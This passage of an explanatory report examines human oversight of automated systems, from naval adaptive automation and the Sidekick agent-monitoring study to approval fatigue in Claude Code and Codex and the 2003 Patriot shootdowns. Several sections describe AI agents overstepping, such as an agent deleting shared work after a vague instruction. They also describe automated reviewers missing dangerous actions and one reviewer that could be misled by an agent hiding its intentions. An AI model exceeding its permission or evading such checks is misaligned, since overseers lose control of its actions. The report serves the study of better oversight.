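The operator and the system can also share the decision. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which the operator and the computer each suggest transfers and approve the other's suggestions. This helps when the operator has time to answer, but the designer must also decide what happens when they don't. If the task stays with the operator, someone too busy to respond gets no relief, but if it moves to the agent, the operator may again be unaware of the change.

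Neither Parasuraman and colleagues nor Rebensky and colleagues let their participants decide when to hand over a task, so their experiments cannot settle the dispute. The answer probably depends on the task. An officer can easily reverse the agent's identification of a distant airliner, so an automatic transfer does little harm. But an unnoticed transfer of permission to fire could lead to an act that nobody can undo.

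Forecasts can make adaptable automation easier to use. If the system warns the officer that six aircraft will arrive in five minutes, the officer can hand over the routine work before the rush. Forecasts do not help with a surprise attack, so some automatic transfer may still be necessary.

### Rules agreed before the mission

The usual compromise is an agreement made before the mission, like the contract that Barnes and colleagues describe. Operators set a lower and an upper limit on automation for each task, and the system moves only between them. The officer in the example might agree that the agent may take over routine aircraft when demand exceeds 12 points, but must announce the takeover and return the aircraft when demand falls below 8 points or the officer asks. For firing a weapon, the officer might set both limits at consent, so that the agent needs the officer's consent however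 high the workload.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, have worked out such rules for a fleet of uncrewed boats on naval surveillance. The boats may carry out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping clear of each other, and inform the operator afterwards. Actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a conflict need human approval. Operators can choose between these two modes for a task before the mission, and can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it.

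Under this design's detailed rules, an action that needs human approval goes ahead either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown ends. The operator can therefore veto the action, but it does not require their consent, even if the task is locked. Designers who want to require consent should leave out the countdown or make it cancel the action when it runs out.

The evidence for the design is still limited. In a scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat, two naval experts tried one display where the automation mostly proposed tasks and another where it chose them. Neither display was clearly better throughout, so the researchers combined them and showed the result to two more experts, who preferred different levels of automation for different parts of a decision. The researchers describe the switching rules as a concept and list confusion about who is in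 control as a possible disadvantage.

Agreements work best for situations that people foresaw. Suppose the officer agreed that aircraft in a commercial air corridor count as routine. An hour later, intelligence arrives that an attacker may use the corridor as cover. When demand rises, the agent still follows the agreement and takes over the aircraft that now need the officer's attention. The officer has to remember the agreement, realise that it no longer fits and change it while busier than usual.

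A system could reduce this risk by linking each rule to the assumption behind it. When someone enters a report about the corridor, the system could suspend the rule until the officer confirms on the display that it still applies. A single control that returns every task to the officer would also be useful, although it might give them more work than they can handle.

The person on duty may also not be the one who agreed to the rules for moving tasks to the agent. An officer who takes over the watch at 16:00 inherits thresholds that suited someone else. The handover should therefore include the rules, and the new officer should be able to change them before taking charge.

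### Contesting a shift and the monitoring behind it

Even a good agreement can produce a transfer that the operator thinks is wrong. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, argues that operators must be able to understand when and why the level of autonomy changes, and to contest or override the change. He writes about teams of people and drone swarms in disaster response, and asks developers who sets the thresholds, whether there is a limit to what the system may take over, and what the swarm does if it loses contact with the operator.

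Contesting a transfer is difficult because it takes attention, and the system transfers a task when it estimates that the operator has none to spare. Operators can press a "keep this task" button quickly enough in an emergency, but they have to discuss the threshold for transfers later. A log could record what triggered each transfer, what the operator could see at the time and whether they refused it. Operators could then use it to correct the thresholds before the next mission. The log should also show how the task went afterwards, because an operator who often refuses may have good reasons or may be overestimating how much they can handle.

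Longo is particularly concerned about systems that estimate operators' mental state from brain activity, heart rate or eye movements. Their mistakes are hard to spot because they measure the person and not the situation. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of overloaded minutes but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the operator is overloaded 5% of the time, then in 1,000 minutes the monitor would detect 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes and give 95 false alarms in the other 950. About two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

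These figures are invented, but the same thing happens with any imperfect monitor if overload is rare. The problem is worse for people whose bodies react differently from those of the people the software was trained on. If the false alarm rate were 30%, the same operator would get 285 false alarms and 45 correct ones. Longo warns that software trained on neurotypical people may misread neurodivergent operators, take tasks away from them unnecessarily and make them look unfit for the job.

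Longo also expects employers to find other uses for the data, such as deciding on promotions, and doubts that people in a hierarchy can freely refuse monitoring. The system collects more and more information about the operator, who may not know which signal caused a transfer. Explaining each transfer would correct this imbalance, but it would not stop an employer from reusing the recordings. Preventing that requires limits like those suggested for the flood coordinator, such as deleting the data after each shift.

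His last concern is that operators will lose the ability to make difficult judgments if the system takes over whenever the work becomes difficult. This depends on which tasks the agent takes. Under de Greef and Arciszewski's approach, the officer would probably keep the ambiguous aircraft and so continue to practise hard cases. Giving the ambiguous aircraft to the agent would lower the officer's workload faster but leave the officer less prepared for when the agent fails.

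Longo reviews ethical and technical literature and does not test how often these harms occur. Designers can avoid some of them by estimating workload from the number of aircraft or unanswered calls, which the operator can check against the screen. Before adding a heart-rate or brain monitor, a designer should show that it detects overload that the count misses, and that the extra task transfers it triggers improve decisions.

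## Supervising software agents while doing other work

A naval officer who hands routine aircraft to an agent can still see them on the map, but people who give work to a computer-use agent often stop looking at the work. Such an agent runs on a language model and uses a computer much as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It can fill in a spreadsheet while its user writes a report in another window. The user is still the operator because they are responsible for what goes into the spreadsheet, but watching the agent has become their second task.

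Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, surveyed 15 users of generative AI and watched three experts on computer-use agents at work. Many switched to something else while the AI ran and kept switching back to check on it. Others came back long after it had finished or got stuck and had to scroll through a log to find out what had happened. The researchers built Sidekick, a display that sits between the user and the agent, to help with both problems.

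### A colour, a replay and a pause

While the user does something else, Sidekick keeps a small window on top of other windows. It shows one sentence about what the agent is doing and a picture of the agent's screen. A second AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action, and counts an error if nothing changed or if the result does not match the task. The window's background starts green and turns yellow at the fourth error in a row, orange at the seventh and red at the ninth. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent until the user steps in.

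When the user comes back, the agent waits while Sidekick replays the agent's actions with a spoken or written summary and matching screenshots. Colours on the agent's screen then distinguish recent actions from earlier ones. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads out the agent's reasoning and marks each click.

Counting consecutive errors works for detecting a stuck agent, such as one that keeps looking for a table in a closed window, but it gives little protection against a single serious mistake. An agent that emails the wrong file adds at most one error to the count, so the window stays green.

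### The experiment with 30 people

The participants, whose average age was 23, did two-digit sums as their main task while an agent copied exam scores into a spreadsheet. The scores filled three columns of 16 entries, and the researchers had the agent put two random errors into each column. Everyone completed eight sessions of eight minutes, two in each of four conditions. In the first condition, they did both tasks without the agent. In the second, they had the agent and an ordinary chat window. The third added a small window with text summaries, whose colour never changed, and the fourth used Sidekick.

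A correct entry earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 12 and a blank counted as 0. Each correct sum earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1. A column with both errors left in earned 14 × 3 − 2 × 12 = 18 points, and a corrected one earned 16 × 3 = 48. Correcting one error added 15 points, as much as 15 correct sums. The researchers had tried other penalties first. People overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and stopped using the agent when it was larger.

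| | No agent | Chat | Text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Errors left in | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds watching the agent, per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

Sidekick's users left in significantly fewer errors than people with chat alone, about half as many. They did not switch tasks more often, and workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions with an agent. Sidekick's total score was significantly better than the text window's but not chat's (*p* = 0.079), although the paper's abstract reports a significant improvement over both.

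The scoring helps explain why, because leaving in 1.2 fewer errors is worth 18 points, nearly all of Sidekick's advantage on the spreadsheet. But subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about 69 points for sums with chat and 64 with Sidekick. That difference offsets over a quarter of the gain, though it was not significant either and may be due to chance. Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick did not disrupt the main task. One participant disagreed, complaining that too many things were going on, and asked for a simple colour signal on demand.

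The text window did no better than plain chat. One participant said that its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", but the colour would have looked the same if the agent had been stuck for five minutes. The text did change, but another participant found it impossible to read while calculating. The averages imply that people with the text window ended with about 35 of the 48 cells filled, compared with 39 for the other two displays, possibly because they were slower to notice when the agent stalled.

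These users also seem to have watched the agent less than people with chat did, about two minutes per session versus nearly three. Sidekick's users watched the agent for under two minutes and did best. It is safe to look away from an agent if an alert will call you back, but the text window made people feel looked after and didn't warn them.

A green Sidekick window could have the same effect whenever the second model misses a mistake. Two isolated wrong scores would probably not have turned the window yellow, since that takes four errors in a row. The replay and the marks on recent cells may therefore have helped participants find the planted mistakes more than the colours did, even though 21 participants praised the colours. The experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it cannot show which helped most. The agent in the experiment also got one entry in eight wrong, and people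 would have much less reason to watch the replay if their agent made a mistake only once a week.

### Approval requests and the time they take

Sidekick's users mostly choose when to look at the agent. Many agents also stop to ask permission before they act, which protects users only if they read the requests.

If an agent sends 100 requests an hour and the user needs 30 seconds to judge each, judging them takes 50 minutes of every hour. A request arrives every 36 seconds on average, which leaves the user about six seconds for their own work before the next one. Spending only five seconds on each request would cut the total to about eight minutes, but the user could then recognise familiar commands without having time to work out unfamiliar ones.

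These numbers are invented, but real ones can be similar in size. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, inside the company. In their example, 720 of every 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval, which would take six hours of reading at 30 seconds each.

Reading a request carefully may not help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so the user has to open the script to know what they are approving. The researchers found that weaknesses in user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had switched approval requests off, and in 31 the request did not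 explain what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

### What users approve and what they miss

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither document reports how long users spent on each request. OpenAI's account of Codex includes neither review times nor a human approval rate.

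Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one request in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans may need changing more often than commands do, but users evidently still exercise judgment when the agent shows them something they can evaluate.

A test in the second Anthropic document measures vigilance directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

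Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it let through, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the total only slightly, from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing by approving, so someone whose own files are at stake may check requests more carefully. The drop from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click quickly also get through more requests. Anthropic published the test to support a product decision. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps.

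It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, possibly to suit the work, so the modes may not have caused the difference.

Users also find ways around permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users who allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might do. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when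 short of time. The paper warns developers not to mistake this behavior for growing trust in the agent.

### Mental fatigue from supervising AI

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's mental capacity, and link it to difficulty focusing, slower decisions, more errors and a wish to quit.

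Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users in the study had experienced "brain fry," or fatigue from AI overuse. Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, and some were regarded as high performers. *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, adds that the amount of oversight the AI required was the study's strongest single predictor of fatigue, and that workers with brain fry reported 39% more major errors. Where AI replaced repetitive tasks, burnout scores were 15% lower, but brain fry scores were not lower.

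The survey is consistent with the idea that supervising is more tiring than delegating, but it can't show causation. People may take on more AI tools because they are already overloaded. The survey's measure of fatigue is also broad, since it includes anyone who has ever felt it, and the survey can't count mistakes that people didn't notice.

Search Engine Journal says the survey found a productivity ceiling at three AI tools, while Alberto describes the ceiling as a limit on agents. One person can run ten agents inside a single tool, so we could infer little from a limit on tools about how many agents someone can supervise.

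### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

The evidence so far concerns people who are tired or busy today. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi make a further claim about what happens to them over months and years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly like this:

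1. Agents make mistakes that testing before release and a look at the finished product do not reliably catch, so someone has to judge their actions as they work.
2. That someone is usually the user, who is also trying to get their own work done and faces more material than they can read.
3. Under those conditions people fall back on quick, habitual judgments, and approve most of what they see.
4. Meanwhile the agent does the work that used to keep their skills fresh, so they become worse at recognising a bad result.
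5. As the agent improves, they have even less to do and less practice, and the cases left for them are the rare and difficult ones.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" already described most of the last two steps. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop through the agent's training. Developers often train and evaluate language models on users' reactions. If a tired user approves whatever sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would unintentionally make the next version of the agent harder to oversee.

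The evidence for these steps is uneven. Evidence for the third comes from the test with 1,053 people and from interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). These developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they had trouble reviewing the code it wrote, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The interviews are not independent support, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Passi is an author of both papers.

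The evidence that working with agents leads to the fourth step, loss of skill, is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and a study that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Handing over part of a task would probably change brain activity during it, so the reduced connectivity does not show that people lost the ability to write. A drop in vigilance over one long session does not show a loss of skill either, since a night's sleep may restore vigilance. To show a loss of skill, a study would need to test the same people's unaided work before and after months of using an agent.

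Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential problem and compare it with findings that people prefer and trust models that too readily agree with them. A developer could break the loop by checking whether approved actions were correct before training on the approvals.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better explanations are needed, but point out that a tired person may not read them, and that no interface can remove a productivity target that rewards fast approval. The third is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that such agents do not exist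 yet and that laws already require oversight.

Their paper lists some remedies for developers and others for employers. Developers have already tried several, and the rest of the evidence is about how well those work.

### Fewer requests

The most direct remedy is for agents to ask the user less often. In Codex, most actions run in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can edit certain files but cannot reach the network. In OpenAI's example, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and asked the user about the other three. At 30 seconds each, answering three requests would take the user a minute and a half, compared with six hours for all 720.

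This gives the user time to think about each request, provided that the software stops the right ones. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic's check let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases. In most of these, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) is not permission to overwrite the project's history. The companies used different tests, so their figures do not show which check is better.

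When an automated check wrongly allows an action, nobody notices until something goes wrong. Anthropic concedes that automated checking is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer could be misled and would not reliably stop an agent that was hiding its intentions.

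A person who gets three requests a day has more time than one who gets a hundred, but knows less about what the agent has been doing. The automation conundrum predicts that they will be slower to take over. Anthropic's check returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour and would need something like Sidekick's replay to catch up.

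Standing rules are an easier way to reduce requests. The user permits a type of action once, and the agent stops asking about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the most common method in products and the worst for security over time, because permissions accumulate and are never removed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission granted in advance may not fit a later situation. Rules that expire at the end of each session would limit the damage, but the user would get a few more requests in the next session.

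### Better-timed requests

A request from an agent interrupts users least when they have just finished a step of their own work. The agent can save a question about a file name until then, but it has to ask about an attack in progress right away.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, examine this problem for cyber defence on a submarine. A sailor who runs the combat system also watches a display of alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. Most of the alerts come from harmless faults, and some can never be cleared at sea, so the sailor learns to ignore the display. The paper cites a 2023 industry report in which security teams on land received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

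Their design uses data the submarine already records to estimate the crew's workload and the submarine's exposure, meaning how likely a real attack is. Workload is high if, for example, more than 15 other vessels are nearby or the submarine has manoeuvred three times in the past hour. Exposure rises when the submarine is connected to outside networks. If the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, workload is high and exposure is low, so the software holds back minor alerts. During a routine communications period, workload is low and exposure is high, so it shows the sailor more. The software can handle each alert alone, show the sailor the riskiest step in its reasoning, show all the reasoning, or, if the submarine is connected, ask experts on shore.

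Like a count of aircraft, this estimate of workload needs no heart-rate or brain monitor. Separating workload from exposure is also sensible, since an attacker may strike when the crew is busy. But the software may hold back a critical alert, and an attacker who could raise the apparent workload could hide by causing alerts to be held back. Conklin and colleagues recognise this in one table, which excludes signals an attacker might influence, including the volume of other alerts. Yet elsewhere they list alert volume among the inputs to their estimate of the crew's capacity.

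The design has not been tested on sailors, and the link between these data and the quality of human review is a hypothesis. Two safeguards would help test it. The software records every alert it handles alone, so that someone can check what it hid, and it occasionally makes the sailor review some of those alerts for practice.

### Grouping requests by their consequence

A user who judges an agent's actions one by one can miss a harm that no single action causes. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise customer complaints for a supplier. The agent asks to read the complaints, then to save a copy in a project folder, and twenty minutes later to give the supplier access to that folder. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they give the supplier the names and addresses of everyone who complained. The user could refuse much more easily if the agent made a single request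 and stated that the supplier would be able to read 340 customers' personal details.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separates the effect of organising information from the effect of adding more, which few of the experiments on transparency did. It assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and every volunteer approved or refused 12 actions. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequence. Twelve decisions are too few to show whether linking actions to their combined consequence still helps someone who has already seen a hundred requests.

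Grouping can also save time. If ten groups replace 100 requests and each group takes two minutes to review, the user spends 20 minutes an hour on reviews instead of 50. But if the user still has to check all ten actions in a group, each group takes five minutes and grouping saves no time. A user in a hurry may also approve a dangerous action along with nine harmless ones in the same group.

The simplest group of actions to approve is a whole plan, which the user approves before the agent starts. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people take approving a plan more seriously than approving a single command. But the agent may depart from the plan when it meets an obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues report that the developers in the Microsoft interviews tended to expect the agent to follow its plan. Approving a plan is safer if software compares each action with the plan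 and asks for approval again when an action differs from it.

### Actions that someone can undo

An agent needs less supervision if its mistakes are easy to reverse. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because programmers normally use version control, which keeps earlier versions and shows what changed. The user can review all the changes at a convenient time and undo the bad ones, so they keep authority over the result without being interrupted to approve each step.

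Reversing an agent's mistake only works if someone notices it before other work depends on it. The wrong scores in the Sidekick experiment were trivial to correct, but people still left some of them in. Some actions also only look reversible. For example, a user can delete a confidential report from a public website, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

The agent may also be mistaken about which kind of action it is taking. In one incident at Anthropic, a vague instruction led an agent to delete copies of work on a shared server. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a request for approval should show whether the user could recover from the action, so that deleting a temporary file looks different from deleting a shared one. Software that tracks where the backups are should supply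 that information, since an agent that has misunderstood the situation would mislabel the action.

An agent must ask the user before it takes an action that nobody can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking afterward only notifies the user, who can no longer control the action.

### Making the person judge first

Unlike the other remedies, which save effort, deliberate friction adds effort in the hope that people will think before they approve. Its strictest form requires users to record their own judgment before they see the agent's advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this as a guard against automation bias. A dispatcher, for instance, would choose an airport before seeing which one the planner ranked highest. If the choices matched, the dispatcher could go ahead quickly, and if not, they would have a reason to look at the data.

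Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence on friction from earlier experiments with AI advice, not from tests with agents. They also report initial evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. If so, users would be hard to persuade to accept friction, and those who can switch it off probably will. Friction also takes time. At 100 requests an hour, an extra 20 seconds on each adds 33 minutes, which people working to a deadline would not accept. At three requests a day, it adds one minute. Friction is therefore practical only after something else has reduced the number of requests.

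Asking people to decide before they see an agent's proposal suits some decisions better than others. A dispatcher can choose an airport unaided, but a user cannot judge a command before seeing it. The user could instead state in advance what the agent may change, such as "only files in the drafts folder", and software could flag any request that goes beyond that. A lighter form of friction is to ask a question at approval, such as what the user is assuming. People can learn to click through questions too, so each question needs an answer that depends on the case.

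Employers can test whether users review requests carefully before approving them by occasionally inserting one that they ought to refuse, as the experimenters did with the 1,053 testers. Unlike an approval rate, this measures how many bad requests people catch. It may also keep people more alert, because refusals become a normal part of the work. But each planted request takes up some of the attention it is meant to protect, and an employer could use the results to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training.

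For skills that fade over months, they recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, and that employers count this practice as part of the job. A developer who writes some code by hand each week is more likely to recognise bad code from an agent, much as pilots need to practise procedures that the autopilot normally flies. The practice takes up some of the time the agent saves, so employers have to decide in advance how much time to set aside for it.

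## Patriot crews and the legal rules on human control

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, trained people had the formal authority to prevent the launch, but it is much less clear that they could exercise it in practice.

The Patriot is a good test of veto because it can work by either consent or veto. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls the consent mode semi-automatic and the veto mode automatic. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who knows the subject well, with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. But he warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992, so he also has an interest in showing that he was right.

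### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, and the crew launched in self-defence.

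The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped that signal too.

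The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the software chose when to fire.

Published accounts leave the firing mode unclear. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the launch. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode but does not explicitly say which mode this battery was in.

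They also disagree about the time available to decide whether to fire. The ministry puts it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two may have measured different intervals, since neither explains when its interval starts or ends.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

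On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

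US Central Command's investigation gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also classified the aircraft's track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Because the reports seemed to confirm one another, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

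Hawley's version, unlike Central Command's summary, would explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. But his 2007 report also describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, so the false track is less certain than it sounds in the later account. Neither account gives the total time available for the decision.

If Hawley is right about the order, the standby arrangement had turned a veto into a makeshift form of consent. But the same action both prepared the launchers and permitted them to fire, so the tactical director gave consent without meaning to. After that, he could only have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so, which Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

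### Which faults a better display could have fixed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls in the war. The military's encrypted IFF performed very poorly. Air defence systems lacked a common picture of the sky. The Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

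| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification equipment and radar | The aircraft's IFF failed without warning; the battery lacked one set of codes | Interference created a false track, by Hawley's account |
| Classification software | Very broad criteria matched a descending aircraft | The system reported a ballistic missile |
| Training | The crew had learned to trust the system and fire early, but not to recognise false alarms | The tactical director did not know or remember the effect of his order |
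| Doctrine and command | Self-defence rules allowed the launch; the battery had little contact with headquarters | Commanders combined automatic firing with launchers on standby |
| Display | The crew saw a missile symbol | The mode and the launchers' state mattered only in combination |

The display has the weakest evidence against it of the suggested causes. The RAF board did not include it among the eight contributory factors it listed, and the Defense Science Board's unclassified summary does not explain what was wrong with the displays. A better display would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF or connected the battery to headquarters.

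It might still have helped the crew doubt the classification. "Descending towards us, no IFF reply" also describes a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A list of evidence for and against, like the one the Navy tried after the Vincennes shootdown, could have made that possibility easier to see. In the F/A-18 case, a warning that a launcher would fire at the current track once it was made ready could have exposed the misunderstanding before the order went out.

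But a display helps only if operators use it. Hawley's 2007 report quotes Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns, on the operators' "absolute trust in automation" and their apparent lack of awareness of what their displays showed. Their training had taught them to trust the system, and the Army board criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills". The Army had found misclassifications in tests before the war, but it assumed operators would compensate for them and never tested whether they could.

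How much crews could reasonably trust the system's alarms depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one flight in 4,000, it would have raised about ten false alarms along with the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would then have been wrong slightly more often than right. Two of the 11 actual engagements by US Patriots, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

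### How much time a veto leaves for judgement

A veto is useful only if the operator can still judge the case before the launch. An operator first has to notice the alert and understand it, and also needs time to press the control or give the order. The time left for judgement (*J*) is therefore

*J* = *T* − (*n* + *u* + *a*),

where *T* is the time from the alert to the launch, and *n*, *u* and *a* are the times needed to notice, understand and act. The table applies this to both published figures for the Tornado, with invented values for the other times. Its last column assumes that the operator was busy with a radio call when the alert came.

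| Seconds | Ministry's figure | Hawley's figure | Ministry's figure, busy operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| From alert to launch | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| To notice | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| To understand | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| To act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Left for judgement** | **49** | **−1** | **28** |

If Hawley's figure is right, the operator could not have stopped the launch even after deciding instantly that it was wrong. If the ministry's figure is right, the operator could have spent 40 seconds asking headquarters, through the neighbouring battery, about the track, but only if they were watching the screen and not busy with something else.

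Extra time can also bring new evidence. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might have prevented the mistake even if the crew had given the decision no further thought.

An average response time can hide operators who are too slow to use a veto. If operators need 11 seconds on average to notice, understand and act, a veto period of 20 seconds leaves an average of nine for judgement, but if one operator in ten needs 25 seconds, that operator cannot veto in time. Noticing probably takes longest after hours without an alert. Vane described the crews' work as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic, whereas participants in a laboratory expect something to happen within a few minutes. The published inquiries include no measurements of the crews' workload or stress, so nobody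 can tell how far either slowed them down.

The Army later changed Patriot's software and added satellite radio to connect battalions better with higher headquarters, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. It also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion command post. More people can recognise more mistakes, but consulting them uses up some of *J*. In a test of the new software and team described in Hawley's 2007 report, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The test crew's training had fallen short of its goals, so the result does not show whether the new arrangement could work with better-prepared people.

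### Why waiting for consent can cost lives

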